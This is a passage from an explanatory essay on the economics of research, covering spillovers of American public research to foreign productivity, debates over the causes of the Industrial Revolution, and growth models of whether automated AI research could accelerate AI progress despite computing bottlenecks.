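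De Souza and colleagues measure what happened to TFP in 69 other economies over the 15 years after changes in American research budgets. They use the same budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens used to estimate the gains in the United States. The data cover 1980 to 2019 and exclude oil exporters, former Soviet-bloc countries and countries that went through economic collapse or long civil wars.

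Foreign business cycles are unlikely to explain the results, because Congress doesn't raise NASA's budget in response to a recession in Thailand. But a promising new technology could raise both American budgets and productivity everywhere, so De Souza and colleagues use only the part of each budget change that they could not predict from earlier research spending, American productivity, the share prices of research-intensive firms and similar data.

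They find that an increase in appropriations equal to 1% of the federal research stock raises foreign TFP by about 1% after 12 years. The gains are much larger and last longer outside the OECD.

| Peak rise in TFP after a 1% increase | All 69 economies | 23 original OECD members | 40 economies never in the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondefence research | 0.6% | 0.7%, after 7 years | 1.0%, after 15 years |
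| Defence research | 0.4% | no gain | 0.8%, after 10 years |
| Both combined | 1.0% | 0.5 to 0.7%, after 6 to 7 years | 1.8%, after 12 to 13 years |

The increase in each row is relative to that row's own research stock, so the increase in the bottom row involves the most money. (The paper gives both 0.5% and 0.7% for the OECD's combined peak.) Among OECD members, the gains fade to zero by the end of the 15 years.

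The headline result is not an elasticity, because the 1% refers to the initial change in appropriations, and agencies may have spent more than that in later years. If it were an elasticity, growth of 3% a year in American federal research capital would by itself raise foreign TFP by 3% a year, more than three times as fast as American TFP grows.

The gains went mostly to countries that do little research, which is surprising if a country needs its own scientists to use foreign science. De Souza and colleagues think poorer countries gain more because they import much of their machinery, medicine and software, and because they have less old equipment to replace. Many African countries, for example, built mobile phone networks without first building landlines. This differs from ordinary catch-up, in which a country adopts a backlog of old technology, because the technology here is new to everyone.

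American research did not displace research elsewhere. About 11 years after an increase in American nondefence research, private firms' research capital had risen by about 1.2% in the 23 rich countries with suitable data. Part of the foreign gain may therefore come from foreign laboratories responding to American ones.

To compare gains at home and abroad, De Souza and colleagues weight each group's TFP gain by the size of its economy and discount later gains at 7% a year:

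global return ÷ domestic return = 1 + foreign gain ÷ American gain

For nondefence research, the ratio of total benefit to American benefit is between 1.8 and 2.2, depending on which years' GDP is used for the weights. The United States therefore gets about half of the benefit of the research it pays for. Measuring American TFP in the same way as foreign TFP raises the ratio to between 2.4 and 3.3. The paper treats 1.8 to 2.2 as a lower bound, partly because it leaves out countries outside its sample.

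The lower bound is less secure than it sounds. All 69 economies experience the same American budget change in the same year, so there are only 40 years of changes to learn from. The published margins of error don't allow for events that affect many countries at once, a problem the study leaves for future work. Dropping any one country hardly changes the results, but this check would not detect a worldwide boom that happened to follow a rise in American budgets. The defence result is a reason to worry about this, because it is odd that poorer countries would gain from defence research that has no lasting effect on productivity in America. The study is good evidence that American public research benefits other countries, but further work could change the estimate of how much by a good deal.

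### Research at home, adoption abroad

Suppose an American laboratory develops a maize variety that survives drought, and farmers in Kenya plant it. Kenya's growth accounts would show higher productivity and almost no research, so an economist studying only Kenya would credit adoption and miss the American research that made it possible.

The share of an economy's growth that comes from its own research therefore depends on which economy is measured. It is close to zero for a small country that does no research, and higher for the United States. It should be higher still for the world as a whole, which cannot adopt technology from anywhere else. Erdil and Barnett's estimate of a fifth, or a quarter after correction, applies only to the United States and leaves out the contribution of American research to growth in other countries.

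It also leaves out the effect of foreign research on American growth. The OECD results suggest that this effect may be small, since rich countries gained less from American public research than poorer countries did, and only temporarily. But those results cover only American government research, and American firms may learn more from a German or Japanese competitor than from a foreign science agency.

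For a country far behind the frontier, adopting foreign technology can contribute more to growth than everything else for decades. If the frontier in the earlier example stopped advancing, the follower would still grow 3.2% a year at first. After 70 years, its growth would have slowed to 0.8% a year and its productivity would be 3.3 times its starting level, compared with almost 14 times if the frontier had kept advancing. Without further advances at the frontier, its productivity could never exceed five times its starting level. The United States is already at or near the frontier in most industries, so it has much less to gain from foreign technology.

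## Did research cause the Industrial Revolution?

Britain began to industrialise in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before German dye makers and Thomas Edison set up the first industrial research laboratories. It also had little to copy from other countries in cotton spinning or steam power, because it was developing the most advanced technology in both. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a good test of how far growth can speed up without organised research, though it is less useful for judging whether invention mattered, since many people were inventing outside laboratories.

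### A slow acceleration

In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein put British TFP growth at 1.3% a year in 1800–30. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered the estimates, largely by giving less weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. If cotton made up 5% of output and its TFP grew 4% a year, it would add only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. In the revised figures, TFP growth rises gradually to 0.6–0.8% a year in 1830–60.

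*Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2000) checked this with the price-based method that Hsieh applied to East Asia. It found TFP growth close to zero in 1770–1800 and faster growth in 1800–30. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews the later research and also finds a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden take-off. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) dates the peak of British productivity growth to as late as the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when the best-known spinning machines were about 80 to 100 years old.

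Technology could have contributed a lot even though TFP growth was low. The population was rising rapidly, which would normally have lowered living standards in a country with a fixed amount of land. If improvements built into new machines count as technology, technological change accounts for all of the acceleration in labour productivity growth. Sturgill and Giedeman (2016), in *Factor Shares, Economic Growth, and the Industrial Revolution*, add that new technology can change each input's share of national income, in which case TFP leaves out some of its effect. Profits did rise from 17% of British national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, and most of that increase came from the share that had gone to land rents.

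### Why the spinning jenny paid in England

The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that Britain industrialised first because its wages were unusually high and its energy unusually cheap. The new machines used more coal and capital per worker, so they saved money in Britain but lost money elsewhere, and inventors had a reason to develop them only where people would use them.

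Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tests this on the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine that James Hargreaves invented in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time, while the standard home jenny had 24 spindles. Allen calculates the yearly return, i, to a woman who bought one:

price of jenny = sum over 10 years of (yearly saving − repairs) ÷ (1 + i)^t

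yearly saving = daily wage × full days worked × (1 − 1/P)

Here t is the number of years since the purchase, and P is output per hour on the jenny relative to the wheel. In Allen's central case P is 3, so the jenny saves two thirds of the work. An English jenny cost 840 pence, and a full day's spinning paid 6¼ pence. Most spinners worked part-time, which Allen treats as 100 full days a year. Each year the jenny then saved 417 pence and needed 84 pence of repairs, for a return of 38%. Other investments yielded about 15%.

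In France a spinning jenny cost 311 days' pay, compared with 134 in England, and the return on buying one was only 2.5%. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, where the data are much poorer.

Adoption fits these numbers. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories. The French knew about the machine. A government inspector had sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771, and officials tried to popularise it.

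Allen describes the invention of the spinning jenny as research and development. The idea was simple, but Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, needed several years to make it work, with money from a small farmer and merchant. Allen doubts that the work cost more than £500. If all 20,070 jennies had earned what the home model did in his central case, they would have brought in about £14,000 annually after paying 15% on their purchase price. Comin's method, which infers the value of inventions from what people spend developing them, would badly undervalue the jenny. It would do better on spinning inventions as a group, since two earlier inventors reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 on a machine that failed.

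### Were spinners' wages high?

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) object that Allen assumes a woman who buys a jenny spins the same amount of yarn in a third of the time. She might instead keep working the same hours and sell three times as much.

Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, question the wage figures. They collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' earnings from account books, workhouses, spinning schools and other sources. Most spinners in these records earned 3 to 4 pence a day, although Allen later put full-time pay at 8 pence for much of the eighteenth century. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replies that the records don't show how many hours the women worked, and that charities and schools employed the least productive spinners. He had assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, and 40% of 8 pence is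 3.2 pence, about what the records show. Humphries and Schneider think most of the women worked full days, because single women produced only about 25% more than married women.

The table shows how Allen's result changes under each objection. The last row assumes that spinners worked 250 full days a year, that they earned 3.5 pence a day in England, and that French pay was lower than Allen thought by the same proportion.

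| Assumption | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Allen's central case | 38% | 2.5% |
| Same hours, three times the yarn | about 140% | about 54% |
| Full days at low pay, same amount of yarn | 59% | 15% |

Low daily pay therefore doesn't make the jenny a bad purchase in England. The saving depends on a spinner's yearly earnings, and 250 days at 3.5 pence comes to more than 100 days at 6¼ pence. Both objections do more to weaken the comparison with France, where the jenny would have earned a good return in one case and about the same return as other investments in the other.

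Timing is also a problem for Allen's theory. He argues that machine spinning became much more profitable in the late seventeenth century, but that was more than 60 years before Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny. In their answer to his reply, Humphries and Schneider add data and find that neither wages nor piece rates changed in a way that could explain the invention. The piece rates (pay per pound of yarn) are the stronger evidence, because they don't depend on how many hours anyone worked. Allen also points to the growing demand for cotton from the middle of the eighteenth century, which gave an inventor more potential users. Humphries and Schneider suggest that inventors may have wanted yarn that was more uniform.

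### The people who could build the machines

High wages explain even less about where in England industry grew. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. It finds that industry grew in places that started with low wages and many skilled mechanics. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explain little of the pattern.

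*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum, explains the mechanism. As transport improved, counties with poor soil could buy food from elsewhere, so fewer of their people had to farm. Those who no longer farmed moved into manufacturing, where they needed skilled craftsmen alongside them. Craftsmen's wages rose, which attracted more craftsmen, and they learned from each other.

Allen could answer that even a low-wage English county may have had higher wages than France. But if expensive labour was the main reason to use machines, the high-wage south should have had the most reason to use them, yet the textile industry grew up in the north.

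Skilled mechanics mattered because a drawing of a machine is useless if nobody can cut the gears. Mokyr argues that Britain had the world's best engineers, instrument makers and millwrights, and that they learned their skills as apprentices. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) traces one group, the wrights who built and maintained complicated machinery, back to the medieval economy. Research statistics would include little of this training and skilled work.

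### Mokyr's case for science

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks skill was necessary but could not have kept growth going. Earlier societies had windmills and printing presses, but their growth did not last. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he showed that inventions lead to further inventions only if people can explain scientifically why they work. People who know why a technique works can guess which changes will improve it, instead of having to try changes at random.

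Mokyr calls the movement that spread such knowledge the Industrial Enlightenment. Its members published descriptions of technical processes, and manufacturers met scientists in local societies. The historian Margaret Jacob similarly argues that public lectures and textbooks on Newton's mechanics gave British engineers and businessmen a shared way of thinking about machines.

In 2015, the economists Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested whether this educated minority mattered, using subscriptions to the Encyclopédie, the French reference work on the arts, sciences and trades. French cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after 1750 but not before, and general literacy did not predict growth. But there may have been more subscribers in cities where merchants already expected industry to do well, and the evidence comes from France, which industrialised later than Britain.

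Walker Hanlon studied who took out British patents and found that professional engineers emerged as a distinct group during the Industrial Revolution. They patented more than other inventors and worked on a wider range of technologies. Designing new things was becoming a regular job for some people decades before companies had research departments.

Hargreaves doesn't fit Mokyr's theory well. He belonged to no scientific society, and Allen says the spinning jenny needed no new science. But Mokyr's theory is about how growth lasted, so a single case can't refute it, and it is more convincing for the nineteenth century than for the first cotton machines.

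### Science and repair in the steam engine

Both sides can find support in the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Scientists had discovered only in the previous century that air has weight. Newcomen was an ironmonger, and historians don't know how much of the scientists' work he had read. He needed years of trials to get a working engine.

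James Watt, an instrument maker, was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine for the University of Glasgow in the 1760s when he noticed how much steam it wasted. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next steam to enter had to reheat it. Watt measured the loss, and his friend Joseph Black, a chemist, could explain why steam gives off so much heat when it condenses. Watt solved the problem by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder stayed hot. He denied that Black's theory had given him the idea. He also couldn't make the engine work well until the ironmaster John Wilkinson found a way to bore cylinders accurately.

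Science supplied the principle of Newcomen's engine and helped Watt understand its main fault, while craftsmen made both Newcomen's and Watt's engines practical. The general theory of heat engines came later, partly from scientists trying to understand existing engines. Scientific American reports Mokyr's point that scientific understanding allowed people to improve steam engines systematically instead of by trial and error. But the engineer John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine systematically without much theory, by changing one part of a model at a time and measuring the result.

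*Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022) suggests that craftsmen who made instruments for navigation and surveying linked scientific and practical knowledge. Britain had an unusually large number of these craftsmen, and they could turn an interesting concept into a working product.

Steam power added very little to British productivity before 1830, so even if science was entirely responsible for steam power, that would explain little of the early growth.

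### What the episode can say about research

British growth accelerated without industrial laboratories, which supports Erdil and Barnett's view that formal research is only one source of growth. But this doesn't show that laboratories contribute little today, since the easiest mechanical inventions may have needed only a good workshop.

Inventive effort may have been important to the Industrial Revolution. Smeaton's experiments would probably count as experimental development under the OECD's definition, and so might Hargreaves's years of work on the spinning jenny. Allen and Mokyr both treat invention as central, but Allen emphasizes the high wages that made it profitable, while Mokyr emphasizes the knowledge that made it possible. Historians can't calculate what share of growth invention caused, because nobody recorded how much time or money Britons spent on it, and skills, markets, transport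 and scientific knowledge all improved at the same time.

That makes the Industrial Revolution a loose analogy for AI. Besiroglu's "horsepower explosion" remark to Patel is a good argument against explaining everything by one technology. But he described the other changes of the period as innovations too, and better ploughs and canals took inventive work, so the remark doesn't show that invention was secondary.

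The economist Matt Clancy notes in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that people don't usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. AI that can invent therefore has no close precedent, so the Industrial Revolution is not grounds for ruling out a research-led acceleration either.

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a LessWrong response to an essay by Erdil, draws a different parallel between the Industrial Revolution and AI. Europe's population and capital grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher, but rents hardly rose. The post concludes that coal and steam had replaced land as a source of energy. AI could remove a similar limit by replacing scarce labour, as Erdil and Barnett expect. Steam contributed too little before 1830 to fit this timing well, although Britons had burned coal for heat long before then.

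French spinners could use the design of the spinning jenny without paying to develop it, but very few wanted it. If Allen is right that this was because the jenny was unprofitable in France, AI that produced thousands of new designs would raise output only where people found it profitable to build and use them. If his critics are right that the jenny would have been profitable there, something other than cost limited its use, and more inventions would not necessarily have removed that obstacle.

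## Is economy-wide research a fair comparison for AI research that improves AI?

An AI company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of its AI on the chips it already owns. If the AI can do research, the company now has twice as many researchers, whereas a chemist who invents a better paint does not create more chemists. This is the main reason to expect AI research to break with the historical pattern, in which research effort grew only as fast as people could train scientists and pay for laboratories.

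The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI did all the research and its software became three times as efficient every year, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold in a little over four years.

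AI research that improves AI has a precedent, though a very slow one. For most of human history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so growth sped up as the population rose. This feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI systems that do research could restart it.

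### When better software speeds up research

The idea production function from growth theory gives the condition for progress to accelerate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. R is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so A can take the place of R:

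growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research effort (λ ÷ β), is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. A software intelligence explosion is this kind of accelerating progress, with AI systems improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips.

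The table shows how fast software improves, relative to its starting pace, after its efficiency has doubled one, three and ten times, assuming λ is 1.

| r | After 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (the economy-wide value) | 0.23 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 27 |

If r is 1.2, each doubling makes progress only 12% faster, so software would need about 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement, to improve ten times as fast as at the start. If r is 1.9, it would need seven doublings.

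Automation could bring a burst of progress even if r is low. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips available to one leading AI company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Suppose research effort jumps 1,000-fold and r is 0.32. Under the formula, progress would at first be 1,000 times as fast, then slow to its original pace once software is about 26 times as efficient. If software efficiency had been tripling every year, that gain would take about five months instead of three years. The real burst would be smaller, since so many researchers would duplicate each other's work and compete for chips to run experiments on.

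If r stays above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency. With r at 1.2 and software efficiency that starts by tripling every year, this happens after about five and a half years. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this prediction literally, and he treats the date as a sign that the model must stop applying before then. He also points out that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite. For example, if the yearly gain were proportional to A × log A, efficiency would rise very steeply but always be finite.

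Ord thinks earlier models neglect the generation time, which is how long AI takes to produce its successor. Growth can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues say a single training run can now take three months or more. If companies could not shorten that, they would get at most four generations a year, however much each one improved on the last.

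### What is r for AI software?

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of their results, explains that few fields have frequent records of how software improved, partly because it is hard to find out how much computing each version needed. Computer chess is an exception, so they studied Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But a program that plays one game may be a poor guide to AI that has to do thousands of tasks.

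Erdil and Barnett draw on this work in their Epoch AI essay. They concede that if improving software took only research effort, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. So they don't claim that the economy-wide r of about a third applies to AI software. Their case against an explosion depends largely on how much computing power experiments need.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed the question in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, and compared the growth rate of software efficiency with that of research inputs. They found, as in the 2024 study, that improvements get harder to make, so an explosion requires the workforce to grow as the software improves.

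Later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill puts r higher. Chan and colleagues report that the work's central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. That seems quick for the lower end of the range. With λ at 1 and software initially tripling every year, the formula gives 1.7 years if r is 1.9 but nearly five years if r is 1.2. A tenfold speedup in a year and a half would require faster initial progress, which a sudden increase in the number of researchers might provide.

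*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, the same simple method that gives an r of about 5 for computer chips. It uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two thirds each year, which means efficiency triples. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that research effort also triples, which gives an r of 1.

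Other estimates of efficiency growth would give very different answers. The table applies the same method to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
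| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

Erdil and Barnett's objection to the economy-wide r, that it credits research with too much, also applies to the estimates in the first column. Researchers usually measure software efficiency as the improvement in AI that extra computing power doesn't explain. Like TFP, this is a remainder that includes everything else that made AI better. Some of that may be better training data, which companies can buy.

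The growth of research effort is uncertain too. AI companies don't publish how much of their research budgets they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, r is lower than in the table.

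### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI has not yet automated all AI research, so r alone can't tell us whether progress is accelerating today. It also matters how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities:

r × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from efficiency) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures how good an AI model is by combining results from many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

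Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Studies in early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that it made them four times as productive. The index rose about 16 points between the models of early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

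The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and speeding up engineers' tasks speeds up research as a whole by less, since research also needs chips. But an average over more than a year may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The same survey answer would then mean that AI progress has begun to sustain itself. The finding that it has not yet done so is reasonable, but it depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right.

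Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the usual formula shouldn't add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. The formula implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, running more copies of a mediocre AI may not replace a good researcher.

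His model divides AI research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. Software progress can make AI cheaper to run on tasks it already does (efficiency) or let it take on new tasks (capability). Suppose AI can write code but can't choose which experiments to run. Cheaper code soon stops helping, because people still have to choose the experiments. If AI learns to do both but gets no cheaper to run, an AI company has to spread the same chips over more work. So in the model, an explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

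Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts the trend into a share of research tasks by assuming a particular distribution of task lengths, so the capability figure is an indirect estimate that depends on this assumption.

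When he draws values at random from the likely range of every input, an explosion follows in 49% of cases. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. The share of cases with an explosion rises from zero when efficiency growth is in its slowest fifth to 85% when it is in its fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so the 49% applies only if that computing power never runs short.

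### Loops that include chips and the rest of the economy

Besides improving its software, AI could speed up its own development by designing better chips, building more of them, or earning the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research.

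A case with only two technologies shows how such loops combine. Suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and improvements in either let the company run more researchers. Research effort then grows at the combined rate of the two technologies, and steady growth requires:

growth of software = r for software × (growth of software + growth of chips)

growth of chips = r for chips × (growth of software + growth of chips)

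Adding the two lines shows that growth can be steady only if the two values of r add up to 1. If they add up to more, progress accelerates. Values of 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips would be enough, although neither technology could sustain an acceleration by itself.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. The infinity comes from the mathematics, as it does in the simple formula. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation outside software is enough to strengthen the loop. They also find that tasks AI can't yet do would not prevent the acceleration if AI took them over fast enough.

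Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because companies can use new software almost immediately but need years to build a chip factory.

Erdil and Barnett expect the broadest loop, in which machines and AI do every kind of work. Doubling the machines would then double output:

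output = A × K

growth of K = s × A − d

K is the stock of machines, including the chips that AI workers run on. A is now the output from each dollar of machines, s is the fraction of output that the economy reinvests, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. Suppose each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock then grows 7.5% a year (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05), and so does output. That rate is already far above the American growth rate, but it stays constant.

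The broad loop accelerates as long as A keeps rising, which only requires r to be above zero, whereas the software loop requires r to be above 1. If the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on research, research effort grows along with output, so technology keeps improving even if r is very small. For example, the economy-wide r is 0.14 if research gets credit only for its measured share of TFP growth. At that value, by the time the economy has ten times as many machines, A has risen by 46% and the stock of machines is growing 13% a year. If r were a third, the stock would be growing 34% a year at that point.

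Erdil and Besiroglu make the general argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Standard growth models have increasing returns, but growth hasn't exploded because people can't produce more workers by reinvesting output. Once AI removes that limit, the same models predict explosive growth. Automating production might have a large effect even without AI research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek review the literature and conclude that automating production alone would change growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines.

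The broad loop requires less from research but much more automation. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, the number of people would limit output again, however many machines the economy built. The loop is also slow at first. With r at 0.14, the tenfold increase in machines in the example takes about 23 years, even if every discovery comes into use immediately.

The loops can also feed each other. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company can complete the economic loop by buying chips with its revenue, long before AI has a visible effect on national output. Erdil and Barnett recommend selling AI for ordinary office work, and a company that did so could spend the proceeds on automating its own research. So far, most of AI companies' spending has been funded by investors, who are betting on that revenue.

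### Which parts of the historical comparison still hold?

Erdil and Barnett say that we need a compelling reason to believe AI will reverse the historical pattern. They argue that scientists have already automated a lot of research with laboratory equipment and libraries of ready-made code, and science did not speed up dramatically. The estimates for AI software also cover only a few years of a young field. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If most recent progress came from such gains, r will fall.

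But people still had to do the research with earlier tools, so better tools did not produce a proportionate increase in researchers. Computer chips are the clearest example. Their r is far above 1, yet they improved at a steady rate for decades. Engineers used better chips to design the next ones, but someone still had to hire and train the engineers. A high r does not cause explosive growth until the technology can replace the people who improve it, so the absence of past explosions is weak evidence about what will happen once a technology can do that.

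The economy-wide r is also a poor guess for AI software, because it averages over fields as different as crops and computer chips. The direct estimates for AI software are unreliable, but they centre on 1 or a little more, and only the lowest comes close to 0.32. A better starting estimate is about 1, though the true value could be less than half or more than twice that.

Research's share of past growth is no better as a forecast, because it depends on how fast research effort was growing. If AI made research effort throughout the economy grow 40% a year, technology would eventually grow 5.6% a year from research alone, even with r at 0.14. That is several times as fast as American TFP has grown from all sources. Research would then supply much more than a quarter of growth, without any change in how productive each researcher was. The gains would still come only after firms built and adopted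 what the researchers invented.

The historical evidence is more useful for that later stage. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own software, from broad capabilities, which help it do other work. AI might learn quickly from tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer at once, and much more slowly from running a hospital ward. AI research could then accelerate while output per hour hardly changed. Rapid improvement in AI software would not by itself make firms reorganise faster than they did to use the electric motor.

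## Would scarce computing power and other bottlenecks stop AI research from accelerating?

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new idea for training AI models works just by thinking about it. They have to train a model with it and compare the results, which takes chips. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them would soon be waiting to run their experiments.

Erdil and Barnett's main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that scarce computing power would hold back research. Their Epoch AI essay points out that, among the kinds of software it compares, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. They accept that this pattern can't show whether researchers could have made the same progress with fewer experiments. That depends on the elasticity of substitution between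 researchers and computing power, which is how easily one replaces the other.

### The ceiling

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as a combination of experiments and thought:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces R in the idea production function. K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the work of researchers (human or AI), and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between K and L. If K and L both equal 1 today, then γ is the percentage by which 1% more computing power raises research effort. For a company that divides its budget efficiently, γ is also computing's share of research spending.

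Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of σ for AI research. As an example they borrow 0.7 from a 2014 study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who estimated how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that researchers' work becomes unlimited while chips stay fixed. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, which leaves:

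F = 0.5^(1 ÷ −0.43) = 2^2.33 ≈ 5

Progress could therefore go at most five times as fast, even with infinitely many AI researchers who never duplicated each other's work. Ten times as much research work would make progress 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much would make it 4.5 times as fast. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

The ceiling is very sensitive to both parameters.

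| Maximum speed of progress with chips fixed | γ = 1/3 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 3 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| σ = 0.7 | 13 times | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| σ = 0.83 | 243 times | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| σ = 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett conclude that at 0.7 an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says it is unclear how they reached this figure, but the formula supports it. With equal weights, 1% more research work at first raises effective effort by only 0.5%, so progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 2. As researchers become more abundant, adding more helps less, and the required r rises. Acceleration ends before a tenfold gain for any r below about 3.7, and it never starts at the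 central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

If the elasticity is 1, there is no ceiling, but a fixed supply of chips can still keep progress from accelerating. The formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ), and progress accelerates on fixed chips only if (1 − γ) × r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing takes 59 to 75% of AI companies' research spending. If γ is two thirds, r has to exceed 3, and their central estimates of r are all lower than that.

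### Opposite answers from the same companies

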